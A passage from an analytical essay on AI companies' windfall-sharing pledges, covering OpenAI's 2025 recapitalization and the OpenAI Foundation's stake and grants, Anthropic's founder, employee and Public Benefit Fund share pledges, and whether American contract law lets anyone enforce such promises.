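Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI expected the new structure to satisfy a commitment it had made the previous fall to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that investors in the two latest funding rounds could reportedly take back $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its deadlines for ending nonprofit control.

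The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general had obtained conditions on safety and control and decided not to object. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the new company, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. Microsoft held about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI said this share would have been 32.5% without the latest funding rounds. All shareholders now owned the same type of stock, with no cap on returns.

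### The Foundation's warrant and its $25 billion commitment

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires in October 2040, after 15 years. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives.

Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion at the time of the recapitalization, so a tenfold rise in the share price would make it worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares didn't change. The Information quoted a person involved in the talks as saying that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at that valuation. But OpenAI is likely to sell many new shares before 2040. If it doubled the number of shares, the company would have to be worth about $10 trillion for the share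 price to rise tenfold.

OpenAI's announcement describes the additional equity only as "significant" and gives no formula, so outsiders can't calculate what the warrant would pay. The warrant partly replaces the residual claim, because it too is worth most if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, but the residual claim had no expiry date.

Taylor announced alongside the recapitalization that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment. Part of it would pay for health research, including open datasets and funding for scientists. The rest would go to "AI resilience", which Taylor compared to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect hospitals, banks and power grids from online attacks. Taylor gave no deadline and did not say how the money would be split between the two areas.

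### When a 26% stake is worth more than a cap

A simplified example shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Suppose that the capped claims of all investors and employees add up to $100 billion. Let X be the total, in billions of dollars, that OpenAI ever pays out to everyone with a financial interest in it. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until X passes 100, and then gets every further dollar:

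Nonprofit's money under the cap = X − 100, once X is above 100

With a 26% stake, it gets the same part of every dollar from the beginning:

Nonprofit's money with the stake = 0.26 × X

The two amounts are equal when X − 100 = 0.26X, which happens at about $135 billion.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
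| $120 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit gets more from the stake than it would have from the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, but far less if OpenAI earns a windfall. So the recapitalization cut the public's share most in the case the pledge was meant for.

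The actual capped claims exceeded $100 billion. Fortune's two figures alone add up to $242 billion, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion in total. With $272 billion of claims, the break-even point rises to about $368 billion. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the cap, still nearly three times what the stake would bring.

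The reported yearly increases could change the result completely. If every claim in Levine's total grew by 20% a year and investors received nothing in the meantime, the claims would reach about $812 billion after six increases. The stake would then be the better deal even if OpenAI paid out $1 trillion. This is the extreme case, since investors would probably have collected some money along the way and the increase may not have applied to all of them. Still, nobody can say how much the nonprofit lost without knowing contract terms that OpenAI hasn't published.

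The example also treats a dollar paid in 2045 as equal to a dollar today. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have had to wait for investors to collect first, whereas now it can sell shares as soon as it finds a buyer. But its 26% stake shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares to someone else. The sums leave out the warrant, which would add to the stake's value in the largest outcomes, and the nonprofit's 2% before the caps were reached. They also leave out the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft before there is any profit to divide. The Information reported that those payments now have a ceiling of $38 billion.

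### OpenAI's reasons for dropping the cap

OpenAI's main argument is that it needed the money. Altman wrote in his letter that making its services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. A company that can't afford computing power won't earn a windfall, and if it fails, a right to all of its excess profits is worth nothing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point at the Musk trial. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* quotes him as saying that "if the pie became larger, obviously the nonprofit would benefit as well".

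In the simplified example, the nonprofit gets $900 billion under the cap when OpenAI pays out $1 trillion. For a 26% stake to yield the same amount, OpenAI would have to pay out almost $3.5 trillion. The nonprofit would therefore get less without the cap unless removing it made the company about three and a half times as profitable. That could happen if OpenAI would otherwise have fallen behind its rivals for lack of money, but it's much harder to believe if investors would have supplied most of the money anyway.

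Altman also argued that the cap suited a world with one dominant AGI company, but that there would actually be many. This argument has some merit. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits low, investors may never reach their limits, and the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares, as in the upper rows of the table. But Lovely points out that caps affect investors only if OpenAI does extremely well, and asks why anyone spent so much effort on removing them if nobody expected that.

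One answer is that investors dislike complicated contracts even when the unusual terms are unlikely to matter. Someone buying a capped interest has to work out who gets paid first and how large the limit will be in a given year, and would find the interest harder to sell than ordinary shares. But Microsoft's cap was already close to limiting its returns. Its new shares were worth $135 billion on the day the recapitalization closed, while its old contract could have paid at most $92 billion, or $110 billion after one 20% increase. Microsoft gave something in return by agreeing to changes in its partnership with OpenAI.

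The strongest part of OpenAI's case is that the nonprofit now has resources it can use. It had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. Its residual claim might have been worth a fortune one day, but it couldn't have paid for a vaccine trial that year. Taylor called the new stake "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If AI could cause serious harm within a few years, money to prevent it is worth much more now than after the company has paid off its investors. This argument doesn't depend on the stake being 26%, though, since a larger one would have supplied more money just as early.

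### Did OpenAI need to lift the cap on old investments?

Mowshowitz accepts that new investors may have insisted on uncapped shares. But he argues that OpenAI could have sold them uncapped shares and kept the caps on returns from earlier investments. Microsoft and others had agreed to those caps when they invested, and he sees no fundraising reason to give them hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing.

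Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that the cap hindered fundraising, since it let investors earn 100 times their money. That multiple applied only to the first round, so his argument is weaker for later investors, whose returns were capped at single-digit multiples. According to Lovely, OpenAI also told California's attorney general in a letter that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds. But the complaint in the letter was about nonprofit governance, and OpenAI has kept nonprofit control while dropping the cap.

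The reported right to reclaim $26.6 billion gave investors another source of pressure. Mowshowitz doubts they would have used it, because they had invested when OpenAI was, by his account, worth less than $200 billion, and its value had since more than doubled. A threat to withhold future money was more serious. Lovely reported that SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion investment around the time the restructuring went through, and OpenAI was expecting to burn through $115 billion by 2029.

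OpenAI's wish for a simpler structure is a reason to give everyone the same kind of share, but it doesn't determine how many shares the nonprofit should receive. That depends on what the nonprofit's old claim was worth, and the two sides disagree most about that value.

### The dispute over what the nonprofit gave up

Mowshowitz calls the exchange a theft of more than $250 billion, and thinks one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. He leaves the full calculation to others, but the figures he cites allow a rough one. The $500 billion valuation covered the whole company, including the nonprofit's interest. If capped claims could never exceed Levine's $272 billion, the remaining $228 billion belonged to the nonprofit. It received shares worth $130 billion, or $98 billion less. Counting the Foundation's rights to further shares, which it later valued at $26.8 billion, reduces the gap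 to about $71 billion.

The gap grows quickly as OpenAI's valuation rises. Mowshowitz had in mind a stock-market listing that valued the company at $1 trillion. At that valuation, the same subtraction leaves $728 billion for the nonprofit, while a 26% stake is worth $260 billion. The difference of $468 billion is close to his higher figure.

These estimates assume that the claims stay at $272 billion, and Mowshowitz himself thinks Levine's figure was too low. OpenAI has also raised a lot of money since. If the claims rose by 20% a year, they would pass $560 billion after four increases, more than the whole company was worth at the recapitalization. The $500 billion price may also have depended on removing the cap, because investors would pay more if they expected to hold ordinary shares. A loss of tens of billions of dollars at October 2025 prices is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't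 establish it.

Lovely is more interested in scenarios where OpenAI becomes far more valuable than today's prices reflect. He starts from work by Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who used standard models to estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share would make the company worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms Microsoft would get less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit would get nearly all of the rest.

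Mowshowitz, who shares Lovely's conclusion, thinks that calculation is "deeply silly". His more careful version of the same point is that most of the money OpenAI might ever earn lies in the futures where it earns more than $1 trillion. A small chance of a very large payout can account for most of an average. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of paying out $100 billion in total and a 10% chance of paying out $2 trillion, and capped claims total $100 billion. Under the cap, the nonprofit would probably get nothing, but its average payout would be $190 billion. The 26% stake would almost certainly pay it something, but only about $75 billion on average.

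A cautious trustee might still prefer the stake, just as many people would take a sure $75 over a one-in-ten chance of $1,900. A charity that wants to fund research every year has good reason to avoid a nine-in-ten chance of having no money. But the nonprofit's claim was also meant to ensure that the public shared in any windfall. For that purpose, it hardly matters that the claim would usually have been worthless, just as it hardly matters that most fire insurance policies never pay out.

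The two critics also value control differently from OpenAI's board. According to Lovely, Mowshowitz thinks control of the company would by itself justify a stake of 20% to 40%, before counting any profits above the caps. But the Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so this argument is weaker than it would be if the Foundation had sold its control. Mowshowitz is reasonably happy with those terms and says they matter more than the Foundation's share of the profits, if they last and the Foundation uses them wisely.

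In a November 2025 update, the organizers of the open letter compared the result with the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain said that plan would have left a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety or security. The organizers had gained a lot compared with that plan, but their letter had asked OpenAI to show how the restructuring would advance its charitable purpose. Lovely argues that the law required this too, and that a comparison with an even worse plan doesn't meet the requirement.

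### The board that agreed to the exchange

The cap looked fairly strong in 2019. It had a clear trigger and a formula for the amount, and it belonged to a charity that could in principle refuse to give it up. Its weakness was that the people who could refuse on the charity's behalf were also running OpenAI.

The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman, approved the recapitalization unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. Lovely also cites work by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, that documented potential conflicts of interest for three other directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth. OpenAI classes all three as independent. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the new company's board.

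This doesn't prove that the directors got a bad price. They may have believed, for the reasons Altman gave, that the mission needed a well-funded company more than a claim on distant profits. But a charity with a separate board would have had more reason to bargain over the 26%, and the public more reason to trust the figure. California followed that model in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that those deals created foundations governed separately from the insurers, such as the California Endowment.

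### What the Foundation has given away

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. In its tax filing, it reported $167 billion at the end of 2025, $140.2 billion of it in shares and the other $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. It is richer than either Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to a New York Times report on the filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

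Its giving began on a much smaller scale. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, nearly all in one set of grants announced in December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) listed technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy among the causes. The 208 recipients got an average of about $195,000 each. An advisory commission appointed by OpenAI, which included the labor leader Dolores Huerta, had urged the company to give its nonprofit significantly more, according to an Associated Press article published by Fortune (2026).

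In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend $1 billion during the year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that the Foundation would focus on protecting society from risks such as biological threats and on using AI in the life sciences. According to Inside Philanthropy, its community grants stayed small, with another $9.5 million in June and $50 million more planned for later in the year.

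By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tax filing. It had roughly met its target if approved grants count as spending, though much of the money had not yet been paid. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to fulfill.

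A private foundation with the same $167 billion in assets would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year under the 5% rule, while $1 billion is only 0.6%. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* A new organization has fair reasons to start slowly, since it needs staff who can tell good projects from bad ones. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is also in shares of an unlisted company, which are hard to turn into cash.

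Those shares have probably gained a lot of value since the filing. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to California Insider, which would make a 26% stake worth about $222 billion. New share sales may have slightly diluted the Foundation's stake, though a July commentary in Fortune (2026) still put it at 26%.

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, but had not decided when to sell (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The Fortune commentary urged regulators to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed more about the risks of being run by a nonprofit whose mission comes before profit. A listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell shares and pay for the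 $25 billion it has promised. It would also bring in thousands of new shareholders who had paid for uncapped returns and would have good reason to oppose bringing back a cap.

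## How far Anthropic's share pledges bind the company

Anthropic says its pledges will direct roughly 20% of its stock to the "public good". ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists three pledges behind that figure. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. About half of the employees take part in a program under which Anthropic matches the shares they donate. Anthropic itself has promised an initial 5% of its stock to the Public Benefit Fund, which it announced on 18 October 2026.

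Anthropic's share prospectus gives a rough idea of how large each part is. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the co-founders own about 1.69 billion shares, or 10% of the company, so their pledge covers about 8%. The Fund's 846.8 million shares add 5%. If the 20% total is right, the remaining 7% or so must come from employees' gifts and Anthropic's matching shares. At the $83 price in the November offering, the co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, the Fund's shares about $70 billion, and the employee and matching shares nearly $100 billion.

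### The founders' and employees' gifts

The co-founders' pledge doesn't legally bind them. The best evidence is that Anthropic itself told investors the pledges are voluntary and revocable. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so it has good reason to be accurate there. It also has little reason to understate its founders' generosity.

The Associated Press has described the pledge both as 80% of the founders' equity and as 80% of their wealth. The two are nearly the same while almost all of a founder's wealth is in Anthropic shares. But if a founder sold half of her shares and bought property, a pledge of equity might cover only her remaining shares and not the property.

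Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants but whose assets the donor no longer owns. The shares make up just under 2% of the 245 million listed under his name, and were worth about $380 million at the offer price. He can't take them back if he changes his mind about giving away the other 78%, though Lichtenberg reports that he still votes them under proxy agreements.

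The founders can't yet carry out most of the pledge. The Chinese journalist 张 reports in *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元* that they must wait about six months after the listing to sell some of their shares and about a year to sell the rest. The slow start therefore isn't evidence of reluctance. Late 2027 will be a better time to judge, because the founders will have been free to sell for a while and each will know what keeping the promise costs.

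Each founder also chooses where the money goes. Pollard reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, at least one of them plans to give to the federal Trump Accounts for children. That gift would count toward the 80% just as a gift to a malaria charity would.

Anthropic's founders have one less reason than most founders to keep their shares. Their control of the company comes from a special share that carries votes but no claim on profits, so they could give away all their ordinary shares without losing any votes.

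The employee program is the firmest of the three pledges, though Anthropic has publicized it the least. When an employee gives shares to a charity, Anthropic adds Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general voting rights. The Class N shares usually become ordinary voting shares when the charity sells them to an outside buyer. Once the charity has both sets of shares, neither the employee nor Anthropic can take them back.

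Shares that employees have promised but not yet given are less certain. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, and Anthropic could presumably change the match for gifts that nobody has made yet. The 20% figure combines completed gifts with promises that a founder could withdraw at any time. It also doesn't show how soon the money will reach anyone, because the law sets no deadline for paying out a donor-advised fund.

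### What Anthropic promised the Fund

Anthropic already does some work that it considers a public benefit, such as safety research and discounts on Claude for nonprofits, but keeps this work inside the company because it also has commercial value. The Fund is for spending that wouldn't fit inside the company. Anthropic mentions large donations to existing nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", and gives job instability caused by AI as an example of a problem the Fund could address.

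Under the promise, Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares at the start, subject to stockholder approval. It would then add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a "set baseline", but only at the board's discretion.

Anthropic said it was committing the first 5% "today", but the commitment was not final because it still needed stockholder approval. It's unclear whether or when stockholders approved it. Lichtenberg, working from the prospectus that Anthropic filed eight days after the announcement, describes the 846.8 million shares as already in the Fund. Nearly a month after that, Pollard still wrote that Anthropic "plans to dedicate" them. Any remaining vote should be a formality, because the founders now hold a majority of the general stockholder vote.

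EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 21 October that Anthropic also hadn't disclosed the baseline, who would oversee the Fund, or who would receive money and when. Anthropic promised to publish more about governance and the valuation milestones in the coming months, together with a public benefit report.

By Lichtenberg's figures, the 846.8 million shares equaled 5% of the company as of 30 June, counting shares that employees and lenders had a right to receive. Anthropic has since sold new shares to the public and to seven business partners. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders. At $83 a share, the rest represents roughly 1.4 billion new shares, which would have reduced the Fund's stake to about 4.6%. This is ordinary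 dilution, and it didn't reduce the value of the Fund's shares. But the pledge is for a fixed number of shares, so the Fund's percentage falls as Anthropic issues new ones, and Anthropic will probably need to raise more money.

### What happens if Anthropic triples in value

The rule for adding shares can produce very different results, even though it sounds precise. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it listed, and the company's value later triples to $4.5 trillion.

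"Every 50% increase" could be measured from the $1.5 trillion baseline, which would make each step $750 billion. The company has gained $3 trillion, so it has passed four steps. The Fund would receive another 8%, for a total of 13%.

The steps could also compound, with each one starting where the last ended. The first would come when the company was worth $2.25 trillion, the second at about $3.4 trillion and the third at nearly $5.1 trillion. Before the third step, the Fund would receive only another 4%, for a total of 9%. If the board used its discretion to add nothing, the Fund would stay at 5%.

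| Company's value relative to the baseline | Fund's share if steps count from the baseline | Fund's share if steps compound | Fund's share if the board adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% | 5% |

If Anthropic were worth $4.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $585 billion, $405 billion or $225 billion, ignoring dilution. The highest figure is $360 billion more than the lowest, yet Anthropic could say in each case that it had followed the terms it announced.

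Anthropic probably means the steps to compound. If every step counted from the baseline, the Fund would own the whole company by the time its value had risen about 25-fold, which the board and investors are unlikely to have intended. But the announcement's wording fits either method.

The choice of baseline could already matter. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic sold preferred stock at the equivalent of $58.90 per ordinary share, which valued the company at about $1 trillion. If that is the baseline, Anthropic may have passed its first step on the day it listed, with a market value of $1.5 trillion. It had passed no steps at that point if the listing set the baseline. An extra 2% would be worth about $30 billion.

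It also matters whether "value" means the share price or the value of the whole company. The $83 offer price was only 41% above the spring price, but the company's total value had risen by more, partly because new investors had just put in over $100 billion. By the end of the second day of trading, the shares had reached $88.91, about 51% above the spring price, which was just enough to meet the first threshold even under a rule based on the share price. A clear rule would also need to specify how long the price must stay above the threshold, since it can cross it and fall back within a day.

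The board's discretion is a bigger weakness than any of these ambiguities, because Anthropic could resolve the ambiguities by publishing a formula. Anthropic's schedule also loses most of the advantage that O'Keefe and colleagues saw in committing early, while an obligation is still cheap. The directors will decide on each 2% after the company's value has risen, when they know exactly how much they would be giving away.

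There is a reasonable case for some discretion, because a company's market value can rise while its finances are strained. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If the Fund sold a large block of shares while Anthropic was trying to raise money, it could push down the share price. But transferring shares to the Fund wouldn't use any of Anthropic's cash, and the board could delay sales at a bad time without being free to skip the transfer altogether. A rule that added the shares automatically unless, for example, the company risked missing payments to its lenders would protect Anthropic almost as well and bind it much more.

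### What it means for Anthropic to own the Fund

The Fund is an LLC owned solely by Anthropic. The LLC would hold legal title to the shares, but Anthropic controls the LLC, so Anthropic would in practice hold a stake in itself.

This arrangement costs other shareholders nothing until the shares leave the company, and the public receives nothing before then. Suppose investors own all 100 shares of a company, which then creates five more and puts them into an LLC it owns. The investors still own everything, because the new shares belong to a company that belongs to them. If the LLC later gives those shares to a hospital charity, the investors own 100 of the 105 shares, or about 95%, and the charity owns the other five.

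The finance professor Jay Ritter told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the Fund might pay for donations by selling shares, or perhaps one day from cash dividends. A dividend to the Fund would move Anthropic's money from one of its accounts to another, and the public would gain only when the Fund passed the money on.

The Fund's shares are unlikely to give anyone extra votes. Delaware law doesn't allow a corporation to vote its own stock, or stock it holds through a corporation it controls, and the same reasoning probably applies to an LLC. This prevents management from strengthening its own position with shares it has set aside for the public, but it also means that no representative of the public can vote them.

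Anthropic could probably reverse the transfer, because a sole owner can usually change an LLC's operating agreement alone. Anthropic could then direct the Fund to return the shares, or to use them for something quite different from what it announced. An agreement that required an outsider's consent would prevent this, but Anthropic's announcement didn't describe one. By contrast, two early investors in Anthropic, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Neither they nor a later Anthropic board could simply take it back.

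The OpenAI Foundation also owns its shares in its own name, which is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement even though most of the foundation's directors sit on OpenAI's board.

Anthropic would have to disclose less about the Fund than a private foundation must disclose about itself. Foundations file public tax returns each year that list their grants, whereas an LLC doesn't have to publish who received its money. As a listed company, Anthropic must tell investors about anything important to its finances. Investors would probably learn of a $5 billion stock sale by the Fund, but might not learn which organizations received the proceeds. The public benefit report Anthropic has promised could name them, but the company decides what goes into it.

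Anthropic chose an LLC so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and that flexibility is an advantage. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, sending them money directly might be the quickest way to help.

But Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, worries that such payments put a company in a "gray area", because they make it harder to tell how the public benefits. Suppose the Fund paid for laid-off office workers to take a course on using Claude. Some of them might find better jobs, but Anthropic would also gain customers. A charity has to show that it isn't mainly serving private interests, or it can lose its tax exemption. The Fund doesn't have to pass that test. Anthropic has said that none of the Fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations, but that promise doesn't cover spending that helps Anthropic's business.

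The wish for flexibility explains why Anthropic would choose an LLC, but the LLC would still be flexible if an independent trust owned it. The trust could send cash to displaced workers one year and give money to hospitals the next. Anthropic might reply that it doesn't want to hand $70 billion to a body that doesn't exist yet, and that setting one up properly could take years. That would justify keeping the shares for a while, and would be more convincing if Anthropic also set a date for handing them over.

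Mittendorf also told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that he saw the announcement more as a plan for later than as something Anthropic had already done. That description fits even if the shares are already in the Fund, since Anthropic would only have moved them from one part of itself to another. Keeping them there still has some value. Stockholder approval would make it harder for shareholders to object when the Fund starts giving shares away, and people who bought Anthropic stock in November could have known about the plan. Ritter similarly said that the announcement helps investors "know what they're buying".

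### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

The Fund's future depends on Anthropic's directors, and two groups choose them. The first is the company's seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. An LLC whose only members are the co-founders owns this share. Holders of ordinary Class A shares, including people who bought them on the stock market, divide the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside shareholders, hold Class N shares and cannot vote on these matters.

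The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic created the trust to keep the company focused on its mission, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They usually choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Zinner reports that the trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

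These arrangements give the founders more power over the first 5% than over the later additions. If the 5% still needs a stockholder vote, the founders can approve it on their own. They could also reject it, although that would be odd after promoting it. The board decides whether to add each further 2%, and the trust's four directors outnumber the founders' three.

The trust is the Fund's best safeguard inside the company. Suppose Anthropic's value has tripled and the steps compound, so the board is deciding whether to add another 4% of the company, worth $180 billion. If the trust's directors all favored the addition, they could approve it over the founders' objections, and if they opposed it, the trustees could replace them with people who supported it. Anthropic doesn't expect the trust to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy, but a decision of this size would hardly be ordinary.

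This protection is incomplete. The trustees have a general duty to the company's mission, and they could decide in good faith that $180 billion of stock would serve that mission better as pay for researchers. The rule against financial interests also covers only the trustees, not the directors they elect. Within weeks of joining the board, one of those directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, bought about $10 million of Anthropic stock through a company he owns with his wife, according to 张. Another 2% for the Fund would cost that holding only about $200,000, which is unlikely to sway him, but directors who own stock would still be voting on whether to dilute it.

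The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that they can do so together with employees, who hold a class of stock that votes on certain limited matters. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over only after enough of them have left. If he is right, the trust can protect the Fund from a careless board but not from founders and employees who are determined to change course.

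Outsiders have struggled to judge how secure the trust is. A few weeks before the listing, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent. The blogger guessed that the mechanism was in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. With six directors, the board could split evenly, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then have the deciding vote.

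The founders' control can also protect the pledges. At most listed companies, investors who disliked a gift of this size could try to vote out the directors who approved it, but at Anthropic they would lose any vote in which the founders voted together. The founders also have less to lose than other shareholders from further gifts of stock. A founder who keeps a fifth of a $20 billion stake keeps $4 billion, and another 2% for the Fund would cost her about $80 million of that. But the same control means that outside investors and the public can't do much if the founders stop being generous.

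### How the pledges do on the five tests

The three pledges differ most in whether the shares have left the hands of the people who promised them.

| Test | Co-founders' pledge | Employee gifts and match | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger defined? | No deadline reported | Yes, each eligible gift brings a match | Partly, because Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline in October |
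| Is the amount fixed? | 80%, though descriptions differ on whether it covers equity or all wealth | No, it depends on how much employees give | Yes for the first 846.8 million shares, no for later ones |
| Have the assets left the donor's control? | Only shares that founders have already given | Yes, once a charity has them | No |
| Can an outsider enforce it? | No | A charity can defend shares it already owns | Probably not |
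| Is it hard to amend? | No | Yes for completed gifts, probably not for future matches | Probably not |

Anthropic does better on the second test than most companies would, because 846.8 million is a definite number that outsiders can check. But Anthropic has not yet given that amount to anyone, and its promise of later additions, which would matter most in a windfall, is the least firm part of the pledge.

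The pledges could also fail in different ways, which a combined total hides. If one founder broke the 80% promise, the other six could still keep theirs, and charities that already had shares would lose nothing. The Fund has no such protection, because a single board decides what happens to all of its shares. The employee program depends on thousands of separate choices, so no one person can undo much of it, although a change to the match would affect every later gift.

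Anthropic could strengthen the Fund considerably without choosing any recipients. It could publish the baseline and a worked example of the steps, which would settle whether a tripling means 9% or 13%. It could also write into the Fund's agreement that no shares may return to the company, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust must consent to any change to this rule. The trust already exists, so this would take far less time than setting up a new charity, and its trustees don't own Anthropic stock. Founders and employees might still be able to overrule the trust, but they would have to do so openly and for a purpose that would be hard to defend.

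## Who could enforce a broken pledge

Suppose that Larch, the imaginary AI company, earns a windfall and refuses to share it. Anyone who sues needs standing, proof that Larch broke a legal duty, and a court that can order a useful remedy. The main routes in American law are contract law, which gives rights to the other party to the contract; charity law, which gives them to state attorneys general; and the rules for public benefit corporations, which give them to shareholders. None of these ordinarily lets a member of the public sue for a share of the windfall.

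### When a promise to give is binding

Courts enforce bargains much more readily than promises of gifts. They look for consideration, which is something the person making the promise asks for and gets in return. If Larch promises a hospital charity $1 billion and asks for nothing, it can often change its mind, even if the promise was in writing.

The charity may still win if it relied on the promise, for instance by starting to build a new ward. American courts have disagreed about how much reliance is enough. Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, paid $1,000 and then withdrew the promise. In 1927 New York's highest court made her estate pay the rest, mainly because the college had taken on a duty to set up a memorial fund in her name. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to a synagogue. The congregation had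 put the money in its budget, but the court didn't consider that enough reliance.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a charitable pledge is enforceable without proof that anyone relied on it, but few state courts have adopted that rule.

A signed windfall clause can avoid most of this doubt if the company asks for something real in return. For example, the distributor might agree to hire staff by a certain date and publish yearly accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to enforce such a contract, so the distributor could sue for whatever the company owed.

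A statement in an essay is much harder to enforce. In his essay, Altman asks Congress for a tax and doesn't promise that OpenAI will pay anything without one. Anthropic wrote that it was ready to pay its "fair share", but a judge couldn't turn that into a sum of money.

### Could the public sue over someone else's contract?

People outside a contract can sometimes enforce it. If a man buys life insurance and names his wife as the beneficiary, she can sue the insurer after his death, because the contract was meant to give her that right. A restaurant owner who expects to sell lunches to the workers at a planned factory can't sue if the builder walks away, because the contract wasn't written for her benefit, even though she would have gained from it.

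People who lose their jobs to AI probably couldn't enforce a pledge to share windfall profits. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), unemployed residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had taken federal money to train and hire people like them. The California Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no right to sue, because the contracts aimed to improve the neighborhood as a whole. A displaced worker would probably have an even weaker claim, because the pledge would be made to all of humanity.

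A windfall clause could give certain people the right to sue, but few companies would agree to face millions of possible plaintiffs. Giving that right to several independent charities would be more practical. If one of them grew too friendly with the company to complain, another could still go to court.

### Why the parties can usually change the terms

The people who make a contract can generally agree to change or end it, because its force comes from their agreement. If a landlord and a tenant agree to cancel a lease, the owner of the café downstairs can't insist that the tenant stay. Even someone the contract was meant to benefit can usually lose her rights this way, unless she has already relied on the promise, sued over it, or accepted it at the parties' request.

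OpenAI's return cap ended by agreement. Obsolete reported that Microsoft could have blocked the recapitalization, but Microsoft consented, and so did the nonprofit's board. If everyone with rights under the old contracts accepted the new terms, there was no breach of contract to sue over.

Larch and its distributor could cancel a windfall clause in the same way. The distributor's leaders might be tempted if Larch made them choose between a smaller immediate payment and a long lawsuit. But if the distributor is a charity, its directors can't simply give away a valuable right. They have to act for the charity's purpose, and a state official can challenge them if they don't. This is a good reason to make the distributor a charity rather than another company.

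### Charity law and the attorney general

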